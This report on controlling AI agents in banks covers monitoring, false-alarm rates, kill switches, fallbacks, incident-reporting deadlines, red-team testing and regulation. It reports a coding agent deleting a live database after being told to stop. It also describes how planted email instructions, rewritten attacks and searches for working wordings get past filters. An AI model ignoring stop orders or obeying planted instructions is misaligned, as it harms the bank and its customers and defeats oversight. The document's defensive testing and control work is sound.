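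OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that over five months and tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and none triggered the highest level. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor caught every problem that employees reported separately, but that doesn't show how many problems both the monitor and the employees missed. The monitor reviewed actions after they happened, which may be too late to stop a payment.

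### An agent using an employee's login

Banks are studying how to detect when an agent starts using an employee's credentials, according to The News International's summary of the Reuters report. This could happen if an agent found a password in a chat, or if an employee gave a personal login to an unapproved agent. In either case, the records would show the employee's name.

Unusually fast activity can be a sign of misuse. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a hypothetical administrator who searches for basic facts about a system and then performs many risky operations in quick succession. Google's proposed system would treat this as a sign of an agent or a stolen login and ask the administrator to touch a physical security key. The touch would show that someone with the key was present, but an employee could touch the key and let the agent continue.

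Agents that operate a web browser also leave clues in how they type, scroll and move the mouse. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that these behaviours reliably distinguished seven browsing agents from people. An agent that sends requests directly to a database produces none of these signals, so the bank needs other evidence to detect it.

Behavior alone may not be enough to identify an agent, because ordinary scripts also work quickly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compares an agent with a script that runs the same commands, makes the same pattern of connections, and differs only in the outside service it contacts. The paper's detector flags a program only if it contacts a language model service and runs commands on the computer, so it would miss an agent whose model runs on the same machine.

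The bank's own agents are easier to catch. If the bank knows which machines they run on, it can refuse any employee login from those machines. An alert from this rule would almost certainly be real, whereas most alerts about someone working unusually fast would be false alarms.

### When almost every alert is false

Suppose agents across the bank make 2 million tool calls a day, and 5 are harmful. A monitor catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless calls.

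- False alerts: 1,999,995 × 0.001 ≈ 2,000
- Real alerts: 4
- Share of alerts that are real: 4 ÷ 2,004 ≈ 0.2%

The monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless calls, yet only one alert in 501 is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the bank needs about 42 people working eight hours a day to find four harmful calls a day. The reviewers may well stop looking carefully, as the testers in the approval experiment did.

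This is called the base-rate problem because the result depends on how rare harm is as well as on how good the monitor is. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from widely used agent monitors were false. A bank should expect a much higher share of false alarms if harmful calls are rarer in its live systems than in the test. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) reports that existing systems for detecting malicious employees also produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

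The bank can improve its alerts by monitoring fewer calls. Suppose only 20,000 of the 2 million calls move money, change account details or send data outside the bank, and 4 of the 5 harmful calls are among them. A rule applied only to these calls catches 3 of the 4 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 20 calls. Of the 23 alerts, 3 are real, or 13%, and one person can review them in four hours. The bank misses one more harmful call than before, so it should keep records of the other calls and examine them in less detail.

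It can also rank alerts by expected loss, which is the chance that an alert is real multiplied by what the bank could lose.

| Alert | Chance it is real | Possible loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches the chat channel at 3 a.m. | 1% | $1,000 | $10 |
| Agent asks to release a payment to a new account | 5% | $9,000 | $450 |
| Agent changes the account number of a supplier the bank owes $400,000 | 2% | $400,000 | $8,000 |

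Staff should review the supplier's account first, even though the payment alert is more likely to be real. The chances are estimates, and some harms have no obvious price, such as a possible leak about a takeover, so the bank would have to decide how high to rank them. The bank should also group related alerts, so that 60 suspicious requests from one agent become one case instead of filling the queue.

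### Record-keeping duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao reports that this requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that helps decide on personal loans could be covered, but the payment-enquiries agent probably wouldn't be.

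The article doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim. If the bank says "a person approves every release," then under Zhao's method it would name the policy, the period, the records and who writes them before anyone checks the claim. The claim might become "under version 12 of the payment rule, an employee approved every payment the agent released in December, according to the approval system and the payment system." If the approval records are complete, one payment released without an approval disproves the claim, but proving it requires evidence that the records include every release.

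In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. The EU's MiFID II requires investment firms to keep communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. A bank should assume that these rules also cover messages an agent writes.

US regulators have fined banks whose employees discussed business on WhatsApp, outside the banks' archives. An agent with a new chat connector could also send messages that the archive misses, so the bank should connect the archive to that channel before it lets the agent send anything. It is less clear whether prompts and messages between agents count as business communications. The bank's lawyers need to decide before those records are automatically deleted.

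### Logs as a new store of secrets

The agent can read only 500 customer records a day, but a complete log of its work can expose far more. If the log keeps the full customer record from each of 400 enquiries a day, it could contain 100,000 customers' records after 250 working days, and a thief who got into it could copy them all at once.

The log can usually hold a reference to the data instead of a copy, such as "customer 88213's record, version 7," with a hash to show which version the agent read. A plain hash doesn't protect a short value such as an eight-digit account number, because someone could hash all 100 million possibilities and look for a match. The hash should therefore be computed with a secret key.

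Investigators sometimes need the full text, especially of an email that may have contained a planted instruction. The bank can encrypt that text and store it separately. Kodathala's gateway encrypts message contents, tool values and results. It can later erase a person's encrypted data without deleting the log entries, so the hash chain stays intact. A bank would first have to check that no retention rule still applied to the data.

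The log also needs an information barrier. An investigator who can search every agent's records could read both a deal team's messages and a trader's questions. The bank should therefore limit the investigator's access to the case under investigation and record each search in a log that the investigator can't change.

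## Stopping an agent and keeping the bank running

An alert reduces the damage only if someone can stop the agent quickly. Once the agent stops, the bank still has to serve the customers who depended on the agent's work.

### The cost of delay

Suppose an attacker gets the original example agent to release one payment every minute, before the bank has added any caps. If the bank stops the agent after five minutes, the agent will have released up to 5 payments, worth $25,000. If the bank takes four hours, the agent will have released up to 240, worth $1.2 million.

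Much of that time could be spent finding someone to make the decision. An alert might wait 30 minutes before anyone reads it. The reader might then take three hours to find a manager who will order a shutdown, and engineers might need another 30 minutes to carry it out. In that case, the search for a manager alone would cost up to $900,000.

| Time until the bank stops the agent | Original limits | 4 releases an hour and a $50,000 daily cap |
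|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 releases, $25,000 | 4 releases, $20,000 |
| 30 minutes | 30 releases, $150,000 | 4 releases, $20,000 |
| 4 hours | 240 releases, $1.2 million | 10 releases, $50,000 |

The last column assumes that the employee who approves releases catches none of them. Caps matter even more for data, because the original agent could copy all 2 million customer records in a few calls, and a shutdown after five minutes would be too late.

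Ordinary software has lost money much faster than this. American Banker reports that the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old program in August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes, almost $10 million a minute.

### The shutdown procedure

A bank needs controls outside the agent to stop it, because the agent may ignore an instruction to stop. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a live database after its user told it to stop making changes.

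1. Block the agent's tool calls at the policy gateway. A single rule can refuse every call from every copy of the agent, including releases that an employee has approved but the gateway hasn't yet sent. This takes seconds, and nobody has to know where the agent is running.
2. Revoke its credentials. The authorization server should stop issuing tokens to the agent, and the payment system and customer database should reject its account, because a 15-minute token could otherwise work until it expires. Staff should also change any password the agent may have read.
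3. End its running processes. Engineers should first copy the machine's memory and disk, because deleting a disposable environment also deletes the evidence in it.
4. Find any scheduled jobs and further agents that it started, and stop those too.
5. Preserve the records. The bank should suspend automatic deletion of logs, emails and payment records, and ask the model's supplier to keep its own.
6. Check what changed. Staff can compare the gateway's log with the payment system's list of releases, and compare customer records and scripts with earlier copies.

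A kill switch carries out the first three steps with one command. The fourth is easy to miss because an agent's changes can keep running after it loses access. If the original agent had edited a report script to copy customer data every night, the bank could revoke all the agent's credentials in the afternoon and the build pipeline would still run the script at midnight, using the pipeline's own login. Banks that are reviewing their kill switches also want to identify any processes an agent created, according to The News International. Giving each agent its own identity makes this easier, because staff can search for every job, token and code change under its name.

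The bank should find the cause before it restarts the agent. If a planted instruction caused the problem, the email containing it may still be in the shared mailbox, and the agent could read it again.

### When a pause is safer

Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, told American Banker that taking AI offline while it is handling payments or screening for fraud can itself be an incident if the bank has no fallback. He recommends a series of increasingly strong controls, the last of which is to stop the AI completely.

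| Response | What the bank would do to the payments agent | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Allow 1 release an hour instead of 4 | Activity is unusual but probably harmless |
| Constrain | Block releases but let the agent answer questions | Only the releases look wrong |
| Add human review | Have an employee approve every reply as well | The replies may contain errors |
| Stop fully | Carry out all six steps | Someone may have stolen a credential, or nobody knows the cause |

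A pause can also avoid leaving a payment half finished. Suppose engineers end the gateway's connection just after the payment system releases $8,000 but before the gateway records it. An employee who sees no confirmation might send the money again. With a pause, the gateway finishes the current call and blocks the next one, so the records stay consistent.

The bank can easily reverse a pause if the alert turns out to be false, as most alerts probably will. But a pause at the gateway doesn't stop a script that is already running elsewhere, or a thief who has found another route to the payment system. If the bank suspects either, it should go straight to the full procedure.

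### Who may order a shutdown

Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that a kill switch needs a named person with authority to use it, clear conditions for using it, and someone responsible for explaining the failure to the regulator. They say few banks have settled all three for their highest-risk systems, but they don't give a figure, and both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services. Still, they make a convincing case for naming one person, since a committee may take hours to agree while the agent repeats its mistake.

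The authority to pause or stop an agent can depend on how much disruption that would cause. Any security or payments employee on duty could pause the example agent, since a mistaken pause would only delay some replies. The agent's owner, or a deputy when the owner is away, could order a full stop. The gateway could also pause the agent automatically after an event that should never happen, such as a request for the fake customer record. Someone other than the owner should approve the restart, so that an owner with a growing queue of enquiries doesn't decide alone.

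If a supplier runs the agent, the bank may be unable to end the agent's processes. Duffus and May warn that a named owner has no real authority if the supplier's contract doesn't grant it, and that older software contracts typically don't. The bank can still block the agent's calls and revoke its credentials on the bank's own systems, but it needs the supplier's help to find out what else the agent started.

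### What the bank can undo

The bank can restore an edited script or customer record from an earlier copy, but it may have to correct whatever happened in the meantime. If an agent changed a supplier's account number on Monday and a payment went out on Tuesday, restoring the number on Wednesday won't recover the payment.

A payment is easiest to cancel before it settles, which is when the transfer to the recipient's bank becomes final. Some payments wait hours for the next batch, but an instant payment settles in seconds. After settlement, the bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but a thief may already have moved it.

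The bank can give itself more time by holding each payment for 30 minutes after the agent releases it. If it stopped the original agent after five minutes, it could then cancel all 5 payments. After four hours, it could cancel only the latest 30, and the other 210, worth $1.05 million, would already have gone out. The hold would make about 8 customers a day wait half an hour, which seems a small drawback.

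Nobody can reliably recall a leaked document, because the recipient may have copied it. The bank can replace exposed account numbers and warn the customers, but it can't change their birth dates. If an agent reveals a planned takeover to a trader, the trader will still know about the deal even if the bank restricts their trading.

### Keeping the work going

Duffus and May point out that managers may refuse to turn off a failing system if important work would stop with it. The kill switch then "exists only on paper", they write. They suggest falling back on manual processing, simple rules, a reduced service or another system. Another system helps only if it doesn't have the same fault, and a second agent on the same model might have it.

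The backup plans that Reuters reported cover loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, and banks are testing them, according to The News International's summary. Neither article describes the tests or their results. The three kinds of work need different fallbacks.

Loan processing can usually wait a few hours. Staff can take over the most urgent applications, such as those from customers about to buy a house, and tell other applicants to expect a delay. A bank might also stop accepting new applications for a day.

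Fraud detection can't pause, because customers keep making payments. If screening stops, the bank has to let payments through unchecked or hold them all. Fixed rules could temporarily replace it, for instance by holding every payment above $2,000 to a new recipient. These rules would miss some fraud and delay many honest payments, so the bank would also need staff to review the extra holds.

A financial-crime investigation can often wait until the next day, but banks have legal deadlines for reporting suspicious activity. Staff should start with the cases closest to a deadline and those where money is still moving.

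All these plans need people who can do the work. Suppose an employee takes 12 minutes to answer a payment enquiry by hand, and so can answer 40 in an eight-hour day. The example agent's 400 daily enquiries would then need ten employees. If only three still know how to do it, they can answer 120 a day, and 1,400 enquiries will be waiting after five days. They could release the 8 or so genuine payments first, since those customers need their payments to go through as well as an answer.

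Employees who no longer do the work by hand may forget how, and new ones may never learn. The bank may also have let their logins lapse or stopped updating the instructions. To keep employees in practice, the bank could always send them 5% of routine enquiries. For the example agent, that would be 20 enquiries a day, or about four hours of work. This reduces the savings from using an agent, but without the practice the bank may be unable to turn the agent off.

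### When to tell regulators

US banks must notify their main federal supervisor of a serious incident within 36 hours. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC set this deadline in *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). The rule also covers community banks, according to the OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021). In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires three reports, and the European Commission set their deadlines in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025).

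| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US federal notification | 36 hours after the bank determines that a notifiable incident has occurred |
| DORA initial notification | 4 hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after it becomes aware of it |
| DORA intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification |
| DORA final report | One month after the latest intermediate report |

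Suppose a bank subject to both rules notices a problem with an agent at 10 a.m. on Monday and decides at 4 p.m. that it is serious enough to report under both. The EU notification is due by 8 p.m. that day, and the US one by 4 a.m. on Wednesday. If the bank takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major, the EU notification is still due four hours after the classification. Weekends don't extend the deadlines for the first two EU reports.

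The US rule applies only if an incident has actually harmed a computer system or the information in it. The incident must also have materially disrupted the bank's operations, or be reasonably likely to. That includes disrupting services for a material portion of customers, or a business line whose failure would cause a material loss. The cause doesn't matter, so an agent's mistake can count as well as an attack.

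| What happens | Does the US 36-hour rule apply? |
|---|---|
| The gateway refuses a planted instruction | No, because it caused no harm |
| An agent releases $25,000 to a thief | Probably not, because the loss is small for the bank as a whole |
| A faulty agent forces the bank to turn off fraud screening, and most customers can't make payments for a day | Probably yes |
| An agent emails customer records to an outsider | Only if the leak materially disrupts operations or is reasonably likely to |

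A leak may trigger other reporting duties even when the 36-hour rule doesn't apply. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, generally gives an organization 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after becoming aware of it. New York's financial regulator also has a 72-hour reporting rule for cybersecurity events.

Under DORA, an incident is major if it has a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions. A separate regulation sets the exact thresholds. Recurring minor incidents may together count as one major incident, according to the EU reporting rules reproduced by Glama. A bank should therefore group an agent's repeated errors instead of closing each one separately.

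A bank has little reason to delay notifying supervisors until it fully understands why the agent failed. The US supervisors encourage a bank to contact them if it is unsure whether an incident must be reported, and they generally don't expect to penalize a mistaken notification. DORA doesn't require the root cause until the final report.

A pending US rule would also require the critical infrastructure organizations it covers to report qualifying cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it was still under White House review on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

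### How prepared banks are

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals which part of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. Of these, 87 (38%) chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 79 (34%) chose kill-switch protocols. The other 64 chose either helping affected customers, such as by compensating them, or preparing for attacks.

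The 72% in American Banker's headline is misleading because it adds the two largest groups together. Wolters Kluwer (2026) also overstates the results in a press release, saying that 34% of respondents reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The survey asked only for each bank's weakest area, so the share without a kill switch could be lower than 34%. It could also be higher, since a bank with no kill switch could have chosen reporting if its reporting was even worse.

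The percentages also count people rather than banks. The question covered AI in general, and turning off a model that only scores loan applications is simpler than stopping an agent that may have started other programs. To find out how many banks can stop their agents, a survey would have to ask each bank whether it has a kill switch, who may use it and how long a shutdown takes.

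## Testing the limits and answering supervisors

A limit can look right in the settings and still fail. Someone may have typed $500,000 instead of $50,000, or left an old connection open when the bank split the example agent in two. To find such mistakes, the bank itself has to try to get past each limit. The results also help the bank answer examiners, who have begun asking what controls banks have over their AI tools.

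### Testing without the model

The bank should assume that an attacker already controls the model, and test which limits still work. Testers can replace the model with a short program that has the agent's credentials and sends whatever tool calls they choose. If they only ask the payments agent to release a payment held for suspected fraud, they may learn nothing about the policy gateway, because the model may decline and never send it the request.

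The payment rule has eight checks, which testers can cover with nine calls. The first call should pass every check, and each of the other eight changes one detail so that a different check fails. If testers changed several details at once, the gateway would refuse the call at the first failed check and never run the later ones.

Suppose the first call is a request to release an approved $8,000 payment that is on hold because of a mismatched name. The agent has released one payment in the past hour, and a total of $27,000 today and $410,000 this month.

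| Change to the first call | What the gateway should do |
|---|---|
| None | Release the payment |
| Use the reading agent's token | Refuse, wrong caller |
| Ask for a payment that isn't on the form | Refuse, wrong reference |
| Use a token for a different customer | Refuse, wrong customer |
| Change the reason for the hold to suspected fraud | Refuse, wrong reason |
| Start with 4 releases in the past hour | Refuse, hourly limit |
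| Start with $42,001 released today | Refuse, daily cap |
| Start with $892,001 released this month | Refuse, monthly cap |
| Remove the employee's approval | Refuse, no approval |

If the agent had released exactly $42,000 today, the payment would bring the total to $50,000, and the gateway should allow it. Testers also need to read the reason for each refusal in the gateway's log, since the agent gets the same message for every refusal.

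A few more calls can test cases that aren't in the table. Two copies of the agent could each request a release at the same moment, on a day when the cap has room for only one. The program should also call a tool that no rule mentions and try to connect to the payment system without going through the gateway.

One call per check is reasonable for fixed rules because the gateway should return the same result whenever the request and the totals are the same. The bank can run these calls on a copy of the gateway with invented payments. It should then repeat a few of them on the live system, whose settings may differ, using a held payment of $1 between two of the bank's own accounts.

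### Markers and a simulated hijack

The bank can test whether information crosses a barrier by planting markers, which are made-up phrases that would not otherwise appear anywhere. Testers might put one phrase in the deal team's channel and a different one in the customer database. They then question the bank's agents on behalf of employees who aren't allowed to see either, and search the replies, outgoing mail and logs for both phrases. If one turns up, the testers can tell which system leaked.

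A marker phrase detects a leak only if the agent repeats it exactly, so it would miss an agent that leaks a deal by telling a trader "these two companies may merge." To test whether the agent will guess at a deal from clues, the bank can invent two companies, scatter hints of a merger through records the agent is allowed to read, and ask it on a trader's behalf which companies might be for sale.

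To measure the blast radius directly, the bank can also let the test program run for a whole working day on a copy of its systems, reading and spending as much as it can. In the example, the program should get no more than 4 releases in any hour, $50,000 in the day and 500 customer records. If it gets more, a limit is missing or the access map is wrong.

The result depends on how many agents the attacker controls.

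| Limit | Attacker controls the payments agent | Attacker controls both agents |
|---|---|---|
| The payment must match the form | Holds | Gives little protection, because the reading agent fills in the form |
| The token covers one customer | Holds | Holds, but the attacker can choose the customer |
| Reason for the hold, hourly limit and caps | Hold | Hold |
| Employee's approval | Depends on how carefully the employee looks | Depends on how carefully the employee looks |

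The narrow form makes the second case unlikely, but testing that case shows the bank which limits it would rely on if the form failed.

### Rehearsing a shutdown and repeating the tests

A shutdown rehearsal should measure the time from the alert to the agent's last successful call. The bank should separately time how long staff take to read the alert, make a decision and carry out the shutdown, because each delay needs a different remedy. At least one rehearsal should be unannounced and at night, when the person with authority to stop the agent may be asleep.

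Before the rehearsal, a tester can plant a harmless scheduled job under the agent's name to write the time to a file every minute. If the file is still growing an hour after the shutdown, the team has missed the job. The tester should also check whether the agent's last token and any older passwords still work. Staff can then handle that day's enquiries by hand to test the fallback.

The bank has to repeat its tests after any change of model, tool or permission. A new model doesn't alter the gateway, but the bank can no longer rely on earlier evidence about how often the agent obeys planted instructions. A new tool or permission can open new routes, so staff need to redraw the access map and write new test calls. Some changes come without notice, such as when a supplier updates a model but keeps its name. The nine calls probably take only minutes, so the bank could run them every night.

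### What 1,000 clean trials prove

A bank can test fixed rules with a few trials, but a model may obey a planted instruction once and ignore it the next time. To estimate how often the reading agent obeys, the bank might send it 1,000 emails with planted instructions. Suppose the agent obeys none of the instructions.

The true rate could still be above zero. If each email succeeds with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in 1,000 trials is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

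(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If the true rate were higher than 0.3%, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no successes. The rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. At 10 hostile messages a day, a rate of 0.3% means roughly one success every 33 days.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper bound | Time between successes at that rate, with 10 hostile messages a day |
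|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.4 days |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 334 days |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 9 years |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the bound. One success in 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%, or one success every 21 days.

The trials must also differ from one another. A tester could reach 1,000 trials by sending 50 emails 20 times each. But if the wording decides whether an email works, the bank has tested only 50 attacks, and the upper bound on the success rate is 5.8%. At 10 messages a day, that allows up to about four successes a week.

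### Attackers who adapt

Even a bound from 1,000 different emails understates the risk, because it applies only to messages like the ones in the test, and real attackers look for messages the testers didn't think of. In Ma and colleagues' tests, 28% of rewritten attacks got past a filter that had blocked every fixed attack. At that rate, if an attacker sent 10 messages a day, nearly three would get through.

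Attackers also reuse wordings that work. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always succeeds and the others never do. An attacker who tries 10 random wordings a day will need about 100 days on average to find it. Every message after that will succeed, even though the average success rate across all wordings is 0.1%, well below the bank's upper bound of 0.3%.

If the bank uses a widely available model, the attacker can run this search on their own copy of the agent, and the first message the bank receives may be the one that works. The bank can make the search harder by revealing little about its setup and giving the same reply whether or not an attack made any progress.

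In a better test, skilled testers would get a description of the agent and several weeks to improve their attacks. The bank could record how many attempts they need before the first success. It could use that number to compare two versions of an agent, but not to predict how long a real attacker would take.

Limiting the damage from each successful attack helps however clever the attacker is. One success every 33 days is about 11 a year. If the employee approved every release, those 11 attacks could cost up to $550,000 under the $50,000 daily cap. Under the original limits, they could cost $26.4 million, assuming eight hours of releases each time.

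In *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, says banks may find it harder to test every scenario before launch and asks whether continuous monitoring, ongoing audits and real-time circuit breakers could compensate. These would help, but banks also have to test the circuit breakers.

### US model-risk guidance leaves agents out

In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models, much of which dated from 2011. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

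The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, and it excludes software that only follows fixed rules. It therefore covers neither the payments agent nor the policy gateway that limits it. It could cover a statistical model that decides which payments to hold for suspected fraud, but even if the bank followed it closely there, the bank would still have no federal guidance on the agent that releases the payments.

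The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The OCC says it won't criticize a bank for failing to comply. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism. That seems to allow criticism when a poorly managed model has also caused another problem.

The agencies also said in April that they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request collects comments and imposes no rules. In June, The Daily Record still described the request only as planned.

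Banks remain responsible for their agents in the meantime. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the lack of definitive guidance doesn't remove their obligation to face the risks. Kuehner-Hebert (2026) reports in *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* that the Treasury Department published the first two of six planned voluntary resources in February, an AI risk management framework for financial services and a lexicon of AI terms.

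By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending and sanctions screening, according to The Daily Record's unnamed sources. Examiners also asked about kill switches, who has authority to intervene, and whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own security standards. One source said they asked how the bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach.

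The question about subcontractors is hard to answer because a bank may have a contract with an agent's vendor but none with the company that can change the model it runs on. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 regulates your models, not your AI agents* points out that a vendor's tool may run on another company's model, and that most banks' methods for checking vendors weren't designed to look that far. CIMCON sells risk-management software, but the point applies to any bank that buys an agent.

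### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

On November 4, the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, its first guidance on how examiners should review banks' use of AI. The title, *Super Intelligence* (2026), could mislead readers because AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. The OCC took the term "super intelligence", or SI, from an executive order published in October. It uses the term for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An ordinary customer-service agent therefore counts as SI, and an older statistical model can too.

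The framework has 16 components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its central principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

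The framework illustrates one way to sort agents into risk tiers. A bank may base the tier on the potential consequences, how much decision-making it has handed to the agent and how closely people oversee the agent. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists further factors, several of which distinguish the example's two agents.

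| Factor | Reading agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a mistake | Wrong form, or a missed enquiry | Money goes to a thief |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct the form | The bank may not recover the payment |
| Sensitivity of data | Customers' letters and staff chat | Customer and payment records |
| Scope of permissions | Read messages and fill in a form | Query records, choose replies and request releases |
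| Dependence on other systems | Decides which payments the other agent looks at | Relies on the form and payment records |

The payments agent belongs in a higher tier. The last row is a reason to keep the reading agent out of the lowest tier, because its form determines what the payments agent works on.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A human in the loop reviews and approves an action before it happens, as the employee who approves each release does. A human on the loop actively monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Someone who watches a screen of completed instant payments may not be on the loop, because the money has gone before they can act. A shutdown rehearsal can show whether they could have intervened in time.

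For cybersecurity, Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, or everything an attacker could try to exploit. For more consequential agents, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and recover. The assurance group covers testing, documentation, vendors and internal audit. A bank could have its internal auditors choose some of the test calls, because engineers who missed a case when writing a rule may miss it again when testing it.

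The framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk and should adjust their reviews to the size of the bank and the importance of each use. But Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. The OCC still expects all of a bank's activities to be safe, sound and lawful, so an examiner could object to a dangerous agent without relying on the framework.

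### State examiners and the evidence to keep

Many US banks will also face questions from state examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the state supervisors' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, but many of the largest are national banks under the OCC, so the guide matters most for smaller institutions.

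A bank can prepare for both sets of examiners by keeping its test results. The first four questions in this table are based on those The Daily Record described in June, and the last is based on the OCC's framework.

| What an examiner may ask | What the example bank could show |
|---|---|
| Can the agent access or infer data beyond its limits? | The access map, the marker tests and the test with two invented companies |
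| Can the bank shut the agent down, and who may order it? | Times from the latest rehearsal, and the names of the owner and deputy |
| Do vendors and subcontractors meet the bank's standards? | Contracts, and the name of the company whose model the agent runs on |
| What happens if a vendor has a breach? | A list of credentials to revoke, and the results of the fallback test |
| What may the agent do, and when does a person have to step in? | The current payment rule and the results of the nine calls |

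Each test result should include the date and the versions of the model and rule tested, because a result from before the last upgrade may no longer apply. The bank should also keep the results of failed tests, with a note of what it fixed and the result of the retest.

### Expectations in the EU, the UK and Singapore

The EU has the most prescriptive rules on access. DORA, which already sets incident-reporting deadlines for banks, also requires them to allow only the access to their systems and data that legitimate, approved work requires. At least once a year, banks must test the systems that support critical or important functions. These duties cover computer systems in general, including AI agents.

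Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and pointed firms to existing ones, including those that make senior managers personally accountable. UK banks must also set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and be able to stay within it. If an agent handles payments, the bank therefore needs a fallback that keeps any disruption within that limit.

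Singapore has addressed agents more directly. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover AI agents as well as generative AI. In January 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in any industry. It recommends limiting agents' autonomy and access to tools and data.

Under DORA, the bank would find it hard to justify giving the agent in the original example a login to all 2 million customer records. A US examiner could raise the same concern, but neither the April guidance nor the November framework sets a specific rule on access.

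### Principles or prescriptive rules

US supervisors have so far preferred broad principles. The Daily Record's sources said that AI is advancing much faster than regulators can learn about it and write rules, so formal guidance could soon be out of date. For example, a rule requiring a particular test for planted instructions might become useless once attackers learned to get around the test. Principles also let a small bank with one internal agent do less than a large bank with hundreds.

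Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use existing tools to check that these systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association likewise sees many model risk management principles as a good starting point for agents, even though the April guidance excludes agents.

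Critics answer that principles leave banks guessing. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, says the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agents themselves. It adds that standard insurance policies have significant gaps in AI coverage, so a bank that guesses wrong may have to pay for the damage itself. Attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

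Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

The argument about speed is much weaker against rules about the controls around models than against rules that depend on how models work. Supervisors could require every agent to have its own identity, or every bank to show that it can stop an agent within a set time, and neither rule would go out of date with the next model. The US 36-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents already works this way, since it applies whatever the cause.

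A single cap for all banks could still be wrong for many of them. A daily cap of $50,000 suits the example agent but would stop a large bank's payments desk within minutes. Supervisors could instead require each bank to set its own cap, enforce it outside the model and prove by testing that it holds.
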